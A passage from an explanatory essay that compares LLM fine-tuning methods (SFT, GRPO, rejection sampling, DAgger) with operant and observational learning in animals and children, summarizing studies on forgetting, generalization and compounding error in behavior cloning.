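For the four-way experiment, they used the chemistry questions and four training objectives:

- GRPO samples answers from the current model and gives the below-average ones a negative weight.
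- "1–0 Reinforce" also samples from the current model, but a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so wrong answers have no effect.
- SFT uses GPT-4o's correct answers.
- SimPO, a relative of DPO, uses the same correct answers as SFT and adds wrong answers sampled from an external model. Its loss is −log σ(log π(good | x) − log π(bad | x) − 1), where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

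| Source of the outputs | Without negative examples | With negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | 1–0 Reinforce: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
| Other models, fixed in advance | SFT: much more forgetting | SimPO: much more forgetting |

On-policy training without negative examples (1–0 Reinforce) behaved like full reward training, and offline training with negative examples behaved like SFT. This result counts against another group's explanation that negative examples make reward training resistant to forgetting. It also rules out the SFT loss as the cause of forgetting, because 1–0 Reinforce amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers.

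However, the experiment covers only one task and one fairly small model, and it varied the number of answers per question as well as their source. The SFT data had one answer per question, while GRPO sampled 64, and that difference alone can matter.

### How far the model moves

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much each method changes the model. They could predict forgetting from the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured only on prompts from the new task. This is useful because nobody can list all the old abilities a large model might lose.

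To study how forgetting relates to KL divergence without using much compute, researchers trained a small network to classify handwritten digits as even or odd by naming any digit of the right parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct, so many different policies can score 100%. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the network had learned to classify earlier. In one SFT condition, the label was 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit. In another, it was randomly 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. With about 500 runs and checkpoints per method, a single curve relating forgetting to KL divergence fit both SFT and reward training, with an R² of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect fit). Measures of how far the network's weights had moved reached an R² of at most 0.58. In the language model experiments, the KL curve had an R² of 0.71.

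They also prove a theorem about why reward training stays close to its starting point. If the reward is always 1 or 0 and many policies would always earn a 1, then under certain conditions policy-gradient training converges to the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original policy. The proof treats training as a repeated cycle of filtering the model's answers, which gives the nearest fully correct distribution, and then fitting the model to the result.

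The theorem requires that the available policies form an exponential family, which neural network policies generally don't, and that each round of fitting be nearly exact. It also concerns KL(new ‖ old), while the best predictor of forgetting was KL(old ‖ new), though KL(new ‖ old) did nearly as well in the digit experiment, with an R² of 0.93. So the theorem explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee how any particular language model will behave.

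Shenfeld and colleagues tested the KL account more directly with two controls on the digit network. The task is simple enough that they could calculate, for each picture, the fully correct distribution of labels closest to the network's original predictions. Networks trained with SFT on labels drawn from that distribution forgot less than the reward-trained ones. They also ran SFT on the outputs of a reward-trained network, and the resulting network matched the original's balance of learning and forgetting.

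The network did not generate its own targets in either control, and it received no consequence for anything it did. The targets protected its old abilities because they were close to what it would already have produced. Sampling a model's own answers is a dependable way to get such targets, but not the only way.

### Fresh outputs and stale ones

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *Retaining by Doing* that on-policy data explains why reward training forgets less. They trained four Llama and Qwen models on one of three tasks: following precise instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU), or Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They then measured the average drop across the other two tasks together with a mathematics test and two safety tests. For ordinary SFT they used correct answers from the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The table gives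 the gain on the trained task and the drop elsewhere, in percentage points. A negative drop means the other scores rose on average.

| Model and method | Countdown: gain / drop | MMLU: gain / drop | IFEval: gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 25.5 / 36.4 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.2 / 27.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, REINFORCE | 7.5 / −0.8 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 17.8 / 7.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | 60.4 / −0.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
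| Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT | 10.4 / 29.2 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 24.2 / 5.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, REINFORCE | 11.9 / −0.1 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GRPO | 29.2 / −0.3 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 17.0 / 0.2 |

REINFORCE usually learned less than GRPO, but it forgot far less than SFT in every case except Qwen on IFEval, where the difference was smaller. With rewards of 1 and 0, REINFORCE gives wrong answers no negative weight, so these results, from larger models and more tasks, support the four-way experiment. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for the Llama models on IFEval.

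SFT caused some extreme drops in performance. After SFT on Countdown, the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 on a chat benchmark fell from 41.6% to 0.0%, whereas after reward training it was 42.0%. The SFT model probably retained some of its knowledge, but it may have started to answer every request as if it were a number puzzle.

Chen and colleagues also tested SFT on the learner's own earlier answers, a case the four-way experiment left out. They sampled five answers per prompt from the model before training, kept all the correct ones, and ran SFT on that fixed set for two epochs (passes through the data). The model still forgot a lot. When they trained Llama-3.2-1B on MMLU this way, it lost 34.6 points on the other tasks, compared with 28.9 after SFT on the larger model's answers and 0.3 after GRPO. GRPO also drew five answers per prompt, so the number of answers doesn't seem to explain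 the difference.

Sampling a new set of answers at the start of each epoch largely fixed the problem. On two Qwen models, this version of SFT was at least as accurate as ordinary SFT on the trained task and caused little or no forgetting. New samples also matter to the operant comparison, because a trainer reinforces what an animal has just done, and the animal's next attempt reflects that reinforcement. SFT on an old batch keeps strengthening the behavior of an earlier version of the model. Rejection sampling therefore fits the operant description well only if the developer keeps sampling new answers from the current model.

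These experiments also weaken the claim that KL divergence determines forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across the smaller Llama and Qwen models. In the MMLU case, SFT on the Llama model's own old answers produced a smaller KL divergence than SFT on the larger model's answers (39.3 against 48.4) but more forgetting. KL divergence separates reward training from SFT well but is less reliable for comparing different kinds of SFT.

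Chen and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the direction of the KL divergence. SFT minimizes KL(target ‖ model), which is large when the model gives low probability to something in the target data. Reward training with a KL penalty minimizes KL(model ‖ target), which is large when the model produces outputs that are unlikely under the target. In a simulation, they represented a model as two bell curves, one for its old knowledge and one for the new task. SFT covered the new target partly by taking probability away from the old curve, whose overlap with the old target fell by 0.12. The reward-style update moved the new curve onto the new target and left the old curve largely intact.

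The simulation also shows when this protection fails. With a single bell curve representing the whole model, the reward-style update caused slightly more forgetting than SFT (0.70 against 0.64). With two curves, it began to cause forgetting as the new target moved further from anything the model already did. A model that learns from its own outputs is least likely to forget when the new task is close to what it can already do.

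### Memorizing and generalizing

A separate dispute concerns whether SFT teaches anything that carries over to new situations. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) began it with *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, for which they trained models on a card game and on navigation in a realistic visual environment. In the card game, the model combines four cards into a formula that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Models trained with SFT did well under the training rule but failed under the new one, while models trained with rewards handled the change. Similar differences appeared when the visual details changed.

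The title *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* became a slogan, but it leaves out that the paper's reward training started from a model that had already gone through SFT, which was necessary to stabilize the format of its answers. The paper therefore compared SFT alone with SFT followed by reward training. It also measured skills, as did the studies that responded to it, which tested arithmetic, planning, science and general reasoning. Success on these tests doesn't show that a model has become more honest or better at deciding what to refuse.

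One reply is that reward training leads models to learn from better problems. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue that reward training implicitly favors examples of medium difficulty. This makes sense for GRPO, which learns nothing from a problem when all the sampled answers get the same score. They ran SFT on datasets of varying difficulty, using models that process both images and text, and found that difficulty was critical to how well the models generalized.

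Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced much of the apparent memorization to prompts that never change. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After SFT with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of simple puzzles. When the prompt replaced these commands with the numbers 1 to 4, it solved none. In a "fake" version, the prompt specified substitute commands but the scoring accepted only the old words. The model's success rate there was 93%, so it could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the instruction.

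To fix this, they replaced the usual commands in each training example with four random words and explained in the prompt what each word meant. Dog trainers vary the setting of their lessons for the same reason. The model's success with numbers rose from 0% to 89%, and its success on the original task fell only to 91%.

But varied prompts did not fix performance on the card-game test that had started the dispute. When face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13, the Qwen model scored 7% after SFT on bare answers with varied prompts, compared with 80% after reward training. With worked reasoning added to the demonstrations, SFT scored 86% without varied prompts and 89% with them. The model trained on this reasoning was imitating another model that had already learned from consequences. Lin and colleagues had put Qwen3-8B through reward training on the same games, then sampled 16 of its answers to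 each problem and kept the correct ones as demonstrations.

Karan and colleagues use rewriting to test a different possibility, that expert solutions are useful but written in a way that the learner finds hard to absorb. They compare SFT on the original solutions with SFT on the rewritten ones, and report results in percent. The on-policy method in the table is GRPO for mathematics and self-distillation for the other two subjects. In self-distillation, a copy of the model that can see the expert's answer guides the learner on the learner's own outputs.

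| New task | Before training | SFT, original solutions | On-policy method | SFT, rewritten solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (Qwen2.5-3B) | 31.5 | 24.3 | 45.7 | 49.5 |
| Chemistry (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | 34.3 | 61.8 | 61.8 | 66.0 |
| Medicine (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | 35.3 | 44.8 | 46.6 | 45.8 |

Rewriting also reduced forgetting. In the medical experiment, the model's average score on older abilities fell from 59.7% to 35.3% with the original answers but only to 51.6% with the rewritten ones. Repeated selection also seems to matter, since a single rewrite gave 61.3% in chemistry, no better than the original solutions. Solutions rewritten to suit Olmo, a different model, worked very badly for training Qwen. This supports the suggestion in *Alignment Fine-Tuning* that corrections should come from the model's own likely answers.

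Rewriting can also teach a model behavior that rejection sampling can't. The original Olmo model never solved some chemistry questions, even over many attempts, so a filter would have had no correct solutions to keep. After SFT on rewritten solutions, the success rate on some of these questions rose as high as 67.2%. The comparison with GRPO in mathematics is less certain, because a problem with answer formats or scoring may have lowered some of GRPO's results. GRPO scored 45.7% on the harder levels of the MATH dataset but only 31.3% on MATH-500, which also includes easier problems.

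Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that earlier comparisons gave SFT too little data. In their setup, GRPO samples eight answers to every problem, while a typical SFT dataset has one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve benchmarks outside mathematics, including science, planning and flight booking. The SFT answers came either from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, or from a version of Qwen2.5-7B already trained with rewards on the same problems.

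| Training | Number of SFT examples | Average outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.8 |
| Reward training (GRPO) | – | 43.8 |
| SFT, one answer per problem, from Qwen3-14B | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT, one answer per problem, from the reward-trained model | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT, matched number of answers, from Qwen3-14B | 138,264 | 36.7 |
| SFT, matched number of answers, from the reward-trained model | 138,264 | 43.7 |
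| SFT, matched number of answers, 90% from the reward-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B | about 138,000 | 44.4 |

With enough data, SFT generalized as well as reward training. The mixed dataset's lead of 0.6 points is about the size of the measurement error, and Hou and colleagues didn't repeat the training runs to see how much the results vary. Results were similar on a second base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, where reward training scored 42.5 and the best SFT mixture scored 42.6.

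The extra answers helped because they differed from one another. Performance fell when Hou and colleagues repeated a smaller set of answers while keeping the amount of computation about the same. They had another model label the methods in each solution, such as modular arithmetic or proof by contradiction, and found that larger datasets included more of the rare methods. A model trained without the answers that used rare methods used those methods in 40 correct answers on one reasoning benchmark, compared with 108 for a model trained with them.

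Part of the original gap may come from answer format, though. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with ten options, so guessing should score about 10%. The model trained on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem scored 1.1%, which suggests that it often failed to give its answer in a format the scoring software could read. Excluding MMLU-Pro and a closely related test reduces the model's deficit relative to reward training from about 9 points to 3.

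The source of the answers mattered as much as their number. With the same quantity of data from Qwen3-14B, SFT scored 7 points below reward training. To match reward training, Hou and colleagues needed answers from a reward-trained version of the same model, so their result doesn't show that a developer could have skipped reward training. About 71% of the answers in the dataset were wrong, so this wasn't rejection sampling either. SFT strengthened wrong answers as well as correct ones, and the model generalized better than it did after SFT on the correct answers alone, perhaps because wrong answers often contain correct steps. The model was imitating its reward-trained version, and any selection by consequences had already taken place in that version's training.

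## How far fine-tuning resembles learning by observation

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model trains on answers that a person wrote. The model did not produce those answers and is neither rewarded nor punished for them, so it has little in common with a rat that is rewarded for pressing a lever. SFT seems closer to observational learning, as when a child learns to open a latched box by watching an adult, but it lacks some parts of that process.

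### Bandura's account

In *Social Learning Theory*, Bandura (1971) argues that people learn most of their behavior from examples, because trial and error would be slow and sometimes fatal, for instance when children learn to swim or adolescents learn to drive. He also doubts that anyone could teach a child even single words by rewarding random sounds. Reward training has the same difficulty with rare answers, because a reward cannot reinforce a response that the learner never produces.

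Bandura divides observational learning into four processes:

- Attention: the observer has to notice the behavior and pick out the features that matter.
- Retention: the observer stores the behavior as images or words. Someone who has watched another person walk a route will repeat it more accurately from a string of turns, such as "right, left, right, right, left", than from a mental picture. Rehearsal helps, even if it is only mental.
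- Reproduction: the observer turns the stored version into action, which takes the right component skills and the right body. A young child may know what a driver does but be too short to reach the controls.
- Motivation: the observer needs a reason to act. People may learn a behavior and rarely show it if they expect disapproval.

On this account, people learn a behavior, at least roughly, before they first perform it. Bandura notes that this is hard to show in animals, since the only way to find out whether a rat knows a maze is to have it run the maze. A person who has watched someone else solve the maze can describe the turns.

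### The Bobo doll experiment

Bandura's best-known evidence comes from an experiment he published in 1965. Children watched a film of an adult attacking a Bobo doll, an inflatable toy that rocks back upright when hit. In one version the adult then received a reward, in another a punishment, and in a third neither. Each child then played alone in a room with a Bobo doll and other toys. The children who had seen the punishment imitated the adult less than the other two groups did.

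In the second phase, the experimenter offered the children juice and stickers for each of the adult's actions they could reproduce. All three groups now showed equal amounts of aggression, according to *Albert Bandura*, a teaching page from the University of Texas at El Paso. Macmillan's textbook account, *Imitating the Actions of Others*, adds that nearly all the children could copy what they had seen.

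So the children who saw the punishment had apparently learned as much as the others but held back. The juice and stickers can't explain the learning, because the experimenter offered them only after the children had watched the film. Bandura concluded that acquiring a behavior and performing it are separate, and that rewards mainly affect performance. The experiment is weaker evidence that watching creates new abilities, since most young children can already hit a doll. It shows that the children in the study remembered the adult's particular actions and could put them together on request.

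Bandura also distinguishes teaching a new behavior from two other effects a model can have (in psychology, a "model" is the person being watched). Seeing a model punished can strengthen an observer's inhibitions about something they already know how to do, while seeing the model escape punishment can weaken those inhibitions. A model's actions can also prompt a familiar and acceptable behavior.

### What SFT has in place of each process

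During SFT, the software calculates a loss for every target token, however uninteresting the example, so a language model cannot miss any of them through inattention. But the model can still learn from the wrong features, as a distracted observer might. Lin and colleagues' Sokoban model learned to produce the usual command words and ignored the part of the prompt that replaced them.

A child who imitates an adult a week later needs some stored version of what the adult did. SFT leaves a small change in the weights rather than a memory of the demonstration. The model may be able to recite a passage it has trained on many times, but it can act on a demonstration without recalling it.

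Reproduction fits the comparison better. Bandura says that observers who lack the component skills will copy badly and must first develop those skills through examples and practice. Something similar may explain why the small Qwen model that Wen and colleagues trained on worked solutions did no better on the AIME contest than before. But ordinary SFT never has the model make its own attempts and correct them, as a person does to refine a golf swing.

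The comparison fails most clearly on motivation. SFT directly changes the probability that the model will produce an output, so there is no separate stage at which the model has learned a behavior but might not perform it. Children who saw the adult punished in the Bobo doll film became less likely to imitate the adult. Suppose a developer trains a model on a text version of the film, in which a question is followed by a rude answer and then a reprimand. The loss for each token of the rude answer depends only on the text before it, so the later reprimand has no effect on it. Training makes the rude answer more likely after that question, and it also makes a reprimand more likely after a rude answer.

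The order of the text matters, however. If a label before the answer marks it as rude, the model can learn to be rude mainly after such a label. It would then resemble the children in the punishment group, who could reproduce the aggression but mostly did so when asked. The model might still sometimes be rude without the label, because it uses the same weights with or without it.

A gap between acquisition and performance also exists before SFT. A base model can already write both polite replies and insults, and which it produces depends largely on the preceding text. A few thousand polite demonstrations may mostly make politeness the default, which is closer to prompting a familiar behavior than to teaching a new one.

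Language models can also learn from an example in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. A user might paste in a well-written apology and ask for another in the same style. The model can describe and imitate this example of someone else's work without any change to its weights. This is closer to Bandura's observational learning than SFT is, though the model loses the example once it leaves the prompt.

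### Imitation as an operant

Behaviorists explained imitation as a kind of operant conditioning. In 1941, Neal Miller and John Dollard proposed that people learn to imitate when they are rewarded for copying someone. In their experiments, a leader chose one of two boxes, and observers found a reward if they went to the same box. The observers learned to follow the leader, then copied other leaders in new situations.

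Bandura objects that these observers learned where to go but not a new action. A light above the correct box would have guided them just as well. Miller and Dollard's theory also requires people to perform the matching response before they can learn it, so it can explain why someone repeats a familiar act but not how they first learned it.

In Skinner's analysis, another person's action is a cue, copying it is the response, and a reward strengthens the connection between cue and response. Bandura points out that someone may watch a behavior without copying it, see nobody rewarded for it, and first perform it months later. In that case, there is no response or reward when the person learns the behavior, and the cue is usually absent when they first perform it.

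Donald Baer and James Sherman offered a stronger version of the behaviorist account in 1964. They had a talking puppet praise young children for copying some of its actions, such as nodding. Some of the children also began to copy its bar pressing, although the puppet never praised them for that. In this effect, called generalized imitation, rewards for copying particular acts can produce a general habit of copying that extends to acts nobody has rewarded.

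Bandura has the better argument about how people acquire a specific new behavior, since a general habit of copying doesn't explain how an observer stores a sequence of actions and reproduces it months later. But the behaviorists may be partly right about why people copy at all. The children in the Bobo doll experiment had presumably received years of praise for copying adults, and the experiment can't separate the effects of that praise from an inborn tendency to imitate.

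This dispute hardly affects SFT, because SFT doesn't rely on the learner having any tendency to imitate. Unlike a child, the model doesn't do the imitating itself. The update rule makes the demonstration more likely, and would do so even in a network with random weights, which has no habits.

### Physical guidance

Teaching a puppy to sit by pushing its rear end to the floor may be a better comparison. The trainer puts the puppy itself in the right position, so it doesn't have to watch another dog and work out how to do the same with its own body. SFT similarly puts the demonstrator's words where the model's own answer would go, after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. With teacher forcing, the model then predicts each later token as if it had written the preceding ones itself.

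This comparison explains why SFT can work without another agent for the model to observe. The training text doesn't have to show that a person wrote the answer, though a pretrained model may infer what kind of writer would produce it. The comparison also fits the fact that a demonstration can show behavior the learner would almost never have produced on its own.

However, a trainer who guides a puppy usually gives it a treat once it is sitting, and ordinary SFT has no such reward. Guidance also moves the puppy's body without necessarily changing what the puppy is inclined to do. The puppy may brace its legs, or sit only while the trainer's hand is there. SFT changes the inclination directly, as if a trainer could adjust a puppy's nervous system to make sitting more likely without the puppy ever having sat.

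A single SFT update looks like physical guidance, but the result of many updates can look more like observational learning. Physical guidance teaches one movement, whereas Bandura describes experiments in which children picked up a rule from varied examples. An adult made passive sentences from one set of nouns, and children later used more passives with different nouns when the adult was gone. Lin and colleagues' Sokoban model picked up a rule from varied examples in much the same way.

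### Copying actions and copying results

Researchers who study animals distinguish imitation, in the narrow sense of copying an action, from emulation, in which the learner achieves the same result in its own way. If a dog watches a person slide a door open by hand and then opens it with its muzzle, the dog may have learned only that the door should end up open.

*Would dogs copy irrelevant actions from their human caregiver?* (Huber, Popovová and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier research on Joy, a Weimaraner who had learned to copy her caregiver on command. Joy never faithfully copied a demonstration that lacked an object. Instead, she did something that suited the context or served a similar function. For example, when the caregiver jumped over nothing, Joy went to a nearby hurdle and jumped over that.

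Children often copy more literally than this. If an adult taps a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid to get a toy dinosaur, many children will tap the jar too, even though the tapping does nothing. This behavior, called overimitation, first appears at about age 3 and becomes more common through childhood. In one study, most children copied pointless actions and no bonobo did. Dogs seem to fall in between. In another experiment, 75% of the dogs copied both a useless lever movement and the action that opened a puzzle box, but only about half were still moving the lever after four trials.

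SFT is closer to overimitation than to emulation, because its loss compares the model's predictions with the demonstrator's exact tokens. The loss doesn't distinguish necessary steps from unnecessary ones, so an empty opening phrase counts on the same terms as the answer. If 30% of demonstrators begin a certain kind of answer with "Certainly", the loss is lowest when the model also does so 30% of the time. Children who overimitate, by contrast, can often tell that the extra step isn't mechanically necessary. They may copy it because they take it for a social rule or want to be like the adult.

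The difference between copying an action and achieving its result matters when developers want to teach a disposition, such as honesty, through examples of the behavior it produces. A demonstrator who writes "I don't know" is reporting a gap in their own knowledge. A model that writes the same words after the same question has copied the action, but its report is honest only if it doesn't know the answer either.

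Reward training that checks only the final answer is more like emulation, since any route to the right answer receives the reward. Rejection sampling is also more like emulation, even though it uses the SFT loss, because the model generates its own solution before the developer trains on that solution.

### Dogs taught by demonstration and by shaping

*Social learning in dog training* (Fugazza and Miklósi, 2015) directly compared demonstration with operant conditioning in 38 dogs and their owners. Twenty owners used "Do as I do", in which the trainer performs an action and then tells the dog to copy it. The other 18 used shaping with a clicker and food, and could not lure the dog or give it hints.

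The dogs had to learn two actions they hadn't been trained to do, sliding open a cabinet door and jumping in the air. A dog and its owner succeeded if the dog performed the action five times in a row within 30 minutes. Owners who succeeded in their second session then had 10 minutes to teach the dog a spoken cue for that action. A day later, each dog heard the cue in a different place and then in the original one, while its owner stood still with closed eyes to avoid giving other signals.

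| Test | Demonstration | Shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the door five times in a row | 19 of 20 | 12 of 18 |
| Jumped five times in a row | 14 of 20 | 7 of 18 |
| Responded to the cue in a new place | 11 of 14 | 1 of 11 |
| Responded to the cue in the original place | 14 of 14 | 8 of 11 |

The difference was statistically significant in the new place (p = 0.001) but not in the original place. The difference in how many dogs learned to jump was not significant either. Among the dogs that learned, those given a demonstration were faster at both actions.

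Of the 11 shaped dogs, 8 responded in the original place, so most had learned the action and the cue, but they mostly failed to perform the action elsewhere. Fugazza and Miklósi think that watching the owner gave the other dogs a mental representation of the action, which helped them recall it without familiar surroundings.

But the groups in the cue tests were small, and the results in the table combine the two actions. The tests also left out two dogs in the demonstration group that had learned to jump but not to do it on cue. If they are counted as failures, the difference in the new place is still large, at 11 of 16 dogs against 1 of 11. These two dogs may never have learned the action from the demonstration. Fugazza and Miklósi suggest that seeing the owner jump may only have prompted them to jump, which is one of the effects that Bandura separates from learning.

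The two methods also had different trainers. Fugazza and Miklósi recruited owners who already used each method rather than assigning them at random. The owners in the shaping group were professional dog trainers, while the others had passed an exam in "Do as I do". The dogs therefore had different training histories too. Fugazza, who had introduced "Do as I do" to dog training, also had a stake in the result.

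Both methods used reward, which is the most important limit on the comparison with SFT. The dogs in the demonstration group had first learned to copy people by being rewarded for matching familiar actions, and only later extended the rule to new ones, much like Baer and Sherman's generalized imitation. During the experiment, these dogs performed the action repeatedly, and their owners could reward them with food, petting and praise. The experiment therefore compared shaping with demonstration plus rewarded practice.

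For a language model, the nearest equivalent to the dogs' training is SFT followed by reward training, which is the usual order. The dogs' results therefore don't suggest that SFT alone should generalize better than reward training. In Chu and colleagues' card game, the models that performed best under new rules had also received both demonstrations and rewarded practice.

### Predispositions in observational learning

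Animals' predispositions limit what they learn by watching as well as what they learn by conditioning, so SFT may not avoid the Brelands' problem with instinct even if it is more like observation than conditioning. Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, showed this limit on observational learning with edited videotapes. Laboratory-reared monkeys generally learn to fear snakes after seeing another monkey react to one with terror. Cook and Mineka tested whether they would learn to fear anything that frightened another monkey.

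A fair test required the same display of fear in every condition, because observers learn more fear from a more frightened model. Cook and Mineka therefore spliced the tapes so that the same monkey appeared to show the same fear of either toy snakes or artificial flowers. Each tape also showed the monkey reaching calmly over wooden blocks to get food. The 22 observers watched two tapes in each of 12 sessions. Cook and Mineka then tested whether the observers would reach over the objects to get a treat.

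Monkeys that had watched the snake tapes became afraid of toy snakes, but those that had watched the flower tapes did not become afraid of flowers. In a second experiment, monkeys learned to fear a toy crocodile but not a toy rabbit. In earlier work by the same researchers, monkeys learned to use videotaped flowers as a signal for a reward about as quickly as they did snakes, so they had trouble only with connecting flowers to fear, not with noticing or remembering them.

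The monkeys acquired an emotional reaction rather than copying a skilled action, so the result may not apply to every kind of observational learning. But it is evidence against the idea that a learner will pick up whatever a demonstrator shows it, much as the Brelands' findings with animals were evidence against a similar assumption about conditioning.

Older habits that interfere with copying can be learned as well as innate. Huber and colleagues note that dogs trained to copy people tend to fall back on the actions from their training when they face a novel situation, and that apes do the same. Fugazza and Miklósi suggest that some dogs in the jumping test may have been reluctant to jump in front of their owners because the owners had discouraged them from jumping up on people.

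A single SFT update doesn't face this kind of resistance. In the earlier three-response example, how quickly the demonstrated answer's probability rose depended on the starting probabilities, not on the answer's content. A model's earlier training is more likely to matter for prompts that differ from the demonstrations, where it affects how far the new behavior spreads. Cook and Mineka's result also differs from the drift the Brelands described, because the monkeys never acquired a fear of flowers. The result shows that predispositions can block observational learning, but not that behavior learned by observation later drifts.

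## Why small errors can compound in behavior cloning

In behavior cloning, the learner trains only on situations that the demonstrator got into, whereas a rat learning a maze also trains on the situations its own wrong turns lead to. If the cloning learner later does something the demonstrator would not have done, it may reach a situation its training data never covered, where another mistake is more likely. Researchers call this compounding error. How serious it is depends on the length of the task, whether the learner can undo a mistake, and how well the learner could imitate the demonstrator even with unlimited data.

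### Pomerleau's road-following network

*Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Dean Pomerleau, around 1990) describes how ALVINN, a small neural network, learned to steer a converted Chevrolet van. ALVINN received camera images of 30 by 32 pixels and had 30 output units for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. A person drove for about five minutes at 4 miles per hour while the network learned to predict the person's steering from the current image. ALVINN could then drive at the van's top speed of 20 miles per hour, even on parts of the road it had not seen.

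The human driver was skilled enough to keep the van in the center of the road, so the recording contained no images taken after the van had strayed toward the edge and no examples of how to steer back. ALVINN was bound to stray occasionally, so it needed examples of how to recover.

Pomerleau solved this by using software to shift and rotate each image, making 14 more that showed what the camera would have seen if the van were up to 1.25 meters to one side or pointing up to 6 degrees off course. The software also adjusted the steering for each new image so that the van would head back to the point the driver had been aiming for. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, the software only shifted the images sideways, seven times in each direction in steps of 25 centimeters. Both methods taught the network to recover from mistakes that the driver hadn't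 made.

The method worked because the camera's position was known and simple geometry gave the right steering for a displaced van. For most tasks, corrections can't be calculated so easily. A worked solution to a mathematics problem usually shows only correct steps, and no formula gives the sentence a good mathematician would write after a wrong step.

ALVINN also showed why a network that predicts well on familiar images can do badly on others. One dirt road had poorly defined edges but a clear ditch on its right side, and the network learned to steer mostly by the ditch. It drove well until the return trip, when the ditch was on the left and the van swerved from one side of the road to the other.

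### The quadratic bound

The horizon, H, is the number of consecutive actions or tokens in one episode. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given situation, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Let e be the learner's error rate, meaning how often it would choose a different action from the expert in the situations the expert encounters. A developer can estimate e from demonstrations kept out of the training data. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the learner's total penalty over an episode can exceed the expert's by an amount that grows with the square of H, up to a bound of e × H².

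It follows from a short argument. As long as the learner has matched the expert at every step, it is in a situation the expert would also have reached. The chance that it makes its first mistake at step i is therefore at most eᵢ, its error rate on the expert's situations at that step. The chance that it has made any mistake by step t is at most e₁ + e₂ + … + eₜ. Up to the first mistake, the learner costs the same as the expert. After that, the error rate e gives no information about its behavior, so the proof assumes the worst, an extra cost of 1 at every step. A mistake at step i can then spoil that step and all later ones, H − i + 1 steps in total. Adding these up gives

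extra cost ≤ Σ (H − i + 1) × eᵢ ≤ H × (e₁ + … + e_H) = e × H².

One factor of H comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that mistake can spoil.

Suppose the learner has a 0.001 chance of making an error at each step and never recovers from one. The chance that it has made an error by step t is 1 − 0.999ᵗ, and summing this over all steps gives the expected number of steps lost. The table compares this with a task in which each error loses only one step.

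| Horizon | Steps lost with no recovery | Steps lost if each error costs one step | Bound, e × H² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1 | 1,000 |

Without recovery, an episode ten times as long loses about 75 times as many steps. The factor is below 100 because each episode can have only one first error, and 63% of the long episodes have one. At 1,000 steps the bound is no longer informative, since no learner can lose more steps than the episode has.

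Errors still compound almost as much when the learner occasionally recovers by luck. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. Its formula fits a sequence of yes-or-no answers in which one error reverses every later answer until another error reverses them back. With an error rate of 0.001, the expected number of wrong answers is 4.7 out of 100 and 284 out of 1,000.

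However, the number of decisions in a task can overstate the danger. In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) recommends thinking of H as an effective horizon, which reflects how long a mistake can keep causing others. A driver makes thousands of small steering decisions on a long trip, but the effects of most fade within seconds.

### DAgger and recoverability

The best-known remedy is to collect demonstrations in the situations that the learner itself gets into. Ross and colleagues call their method DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. In its simplest form it has four steps:

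1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording, as in ordinary behavior cloning.
2. The learner performs the task. At every step the expert records what they would have done, but the learner's own action takes effect.
3. The developer adds these situations and the expert's answers to all the earlier data, and trains the learner again on everything.
4. The developer repeats the second and third steps many times, then keeps the version that does best in a final test.

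If the learner drifts toward the edge of the road, the next dataset will include views from the edge together with the expert's corrections. The learner's own driving therefore produces the off-center views that Pomerleau had to calculate.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off. A person demonstrated the steering. With ordinary behavior cloning, the kart fell off three or four times per lap. Bagnell explains that the simple model was adequate for the task and had not overfit, since its error on new demonstrations was close to its error on the training data. More demonstrations didn't help, because one good lap looks much like another. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds of training and never fell after 15.

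In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The cloned player sometimes got stuck against an obstacle because no demonstration had started from that position. Players trained with DAgger also got stuck at first, but they learned how to get out from the expert's answers. The DAgger players traveled an average of about 3,000 units through stages roughly 4,250 units long.

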